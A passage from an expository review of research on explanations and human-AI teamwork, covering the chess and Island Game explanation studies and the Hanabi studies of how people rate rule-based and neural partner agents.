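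*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) assigned people to practise chess endgames over three days with no help, with highlighted moves, or with one of two kinds of written reason. Comparing the reasons with highlighting alone can show whether a reason adds anything beyond seeing a good move, and practising over several days gives people time to learn.

### When an explanation is too heavy to use

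Explanations can also make people play worse. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, because many adults already play the original well. In this version, the Island Game, players take turns claiming nine territories, and win by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource.

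A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. They rely on the idea of a pair, which means holding two of the three territories needed for a win while the last is still free:

- To win in one move, complete a set of three.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. Your opponent can block only one.
- To win in three, make a pair that your opponent has to block, in a way that lets you apply the two-move rule next.

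The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Everyone practised on nine positions and learned which of two moves was right. Half also received explanations based on the rules, in words and pictures. Both groups then took a second test.

The group with explanations did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028) but got worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005). The explanations made no significant difference on one-move wins. The evidence of harm is stronger, because only that result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position.

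Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. An explanation is harmful if its rules are too complex to learn, since people may remember only part of them. It doesn't help if applying the rules takes as much mental work as solving the problem without them. Applying the one-move rule is no easier than looking for a winning move. The two-move rule saves work because people can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, but people's descriptions of their own strategies suggested that they could handle only two to four.

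The window fits these results, but Ai and colleagues estimated its upper limit from the same experiment, so it still needs testing on new rules. Earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, and a student group was too small to give a conclusive result.

The difficulty of using a factor explanation depends only partly on how many factors it lists. A factor such as "pairs" can save a player several steps of calculation, while a short list of unfamiliar quantities may leave the reader to work everything out. Making an explanation minimal and sufficient limits the length of the list but doesn't ensure that a person can use the factors on it.

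### Which Hanabi partners people prefer

In Hanabi, people have to work with the agent as well as understand it. In a 2021 study, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games each with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, and Other-Play, a neural network trained to work with unfamiliar partners. The participants didn't know which agent was which.

The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt they understood it better. Experienced players rated Other-Play much more harshly than beginners did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One player complained about giving the agent information only to see it throw the card away.

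A larger study contradicts the idea that people prefer rule-based partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 people play with two agents each, from a pool of eight. Some of the highest ratings for teamwork went to neural networks trained with off-belief learning, the method behind one of Cyclone's opponents in the Johns Hopkins contest.

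The team's score was only weakly related to the teamwork rating. The correlation was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was left out. At 0.20, scores account for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered out of proportion to how often they happened. Players could press a button when their partner's move looked questionable. Of the times they pressed it after the agent played a card, 43% involved a card the agent should have known was unplayable. The 2025 study also estimates that discarding a known playable card 1 percentage point more often would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. That estimate goes beyond the data, because no agent except the random one discarded such cards more than about 0.5% of the time in games with other AI agents.

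The two studies show that a good score isn't enough to make people like a partner, and that understandable behaviour may help even when nobody explains it. Neither study gave players a factor explanation or SmartBot's rules, so they don't show that readable weights make an agent more likeable, or that an explanation would have made players like Other-Play more.

Explanations might help most when a sound move looks like a blunder. The 2025 study suggests either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to people beforehand. For example, when Cyclone gives up on a colour and discards a 5, its partner may see only a wasted card. To test whether explanations help, researchers could have the same version of Cyclone explain these discards to half of its partners, and measure separately whether those players predict its next discard, score more points and want to play with it again.
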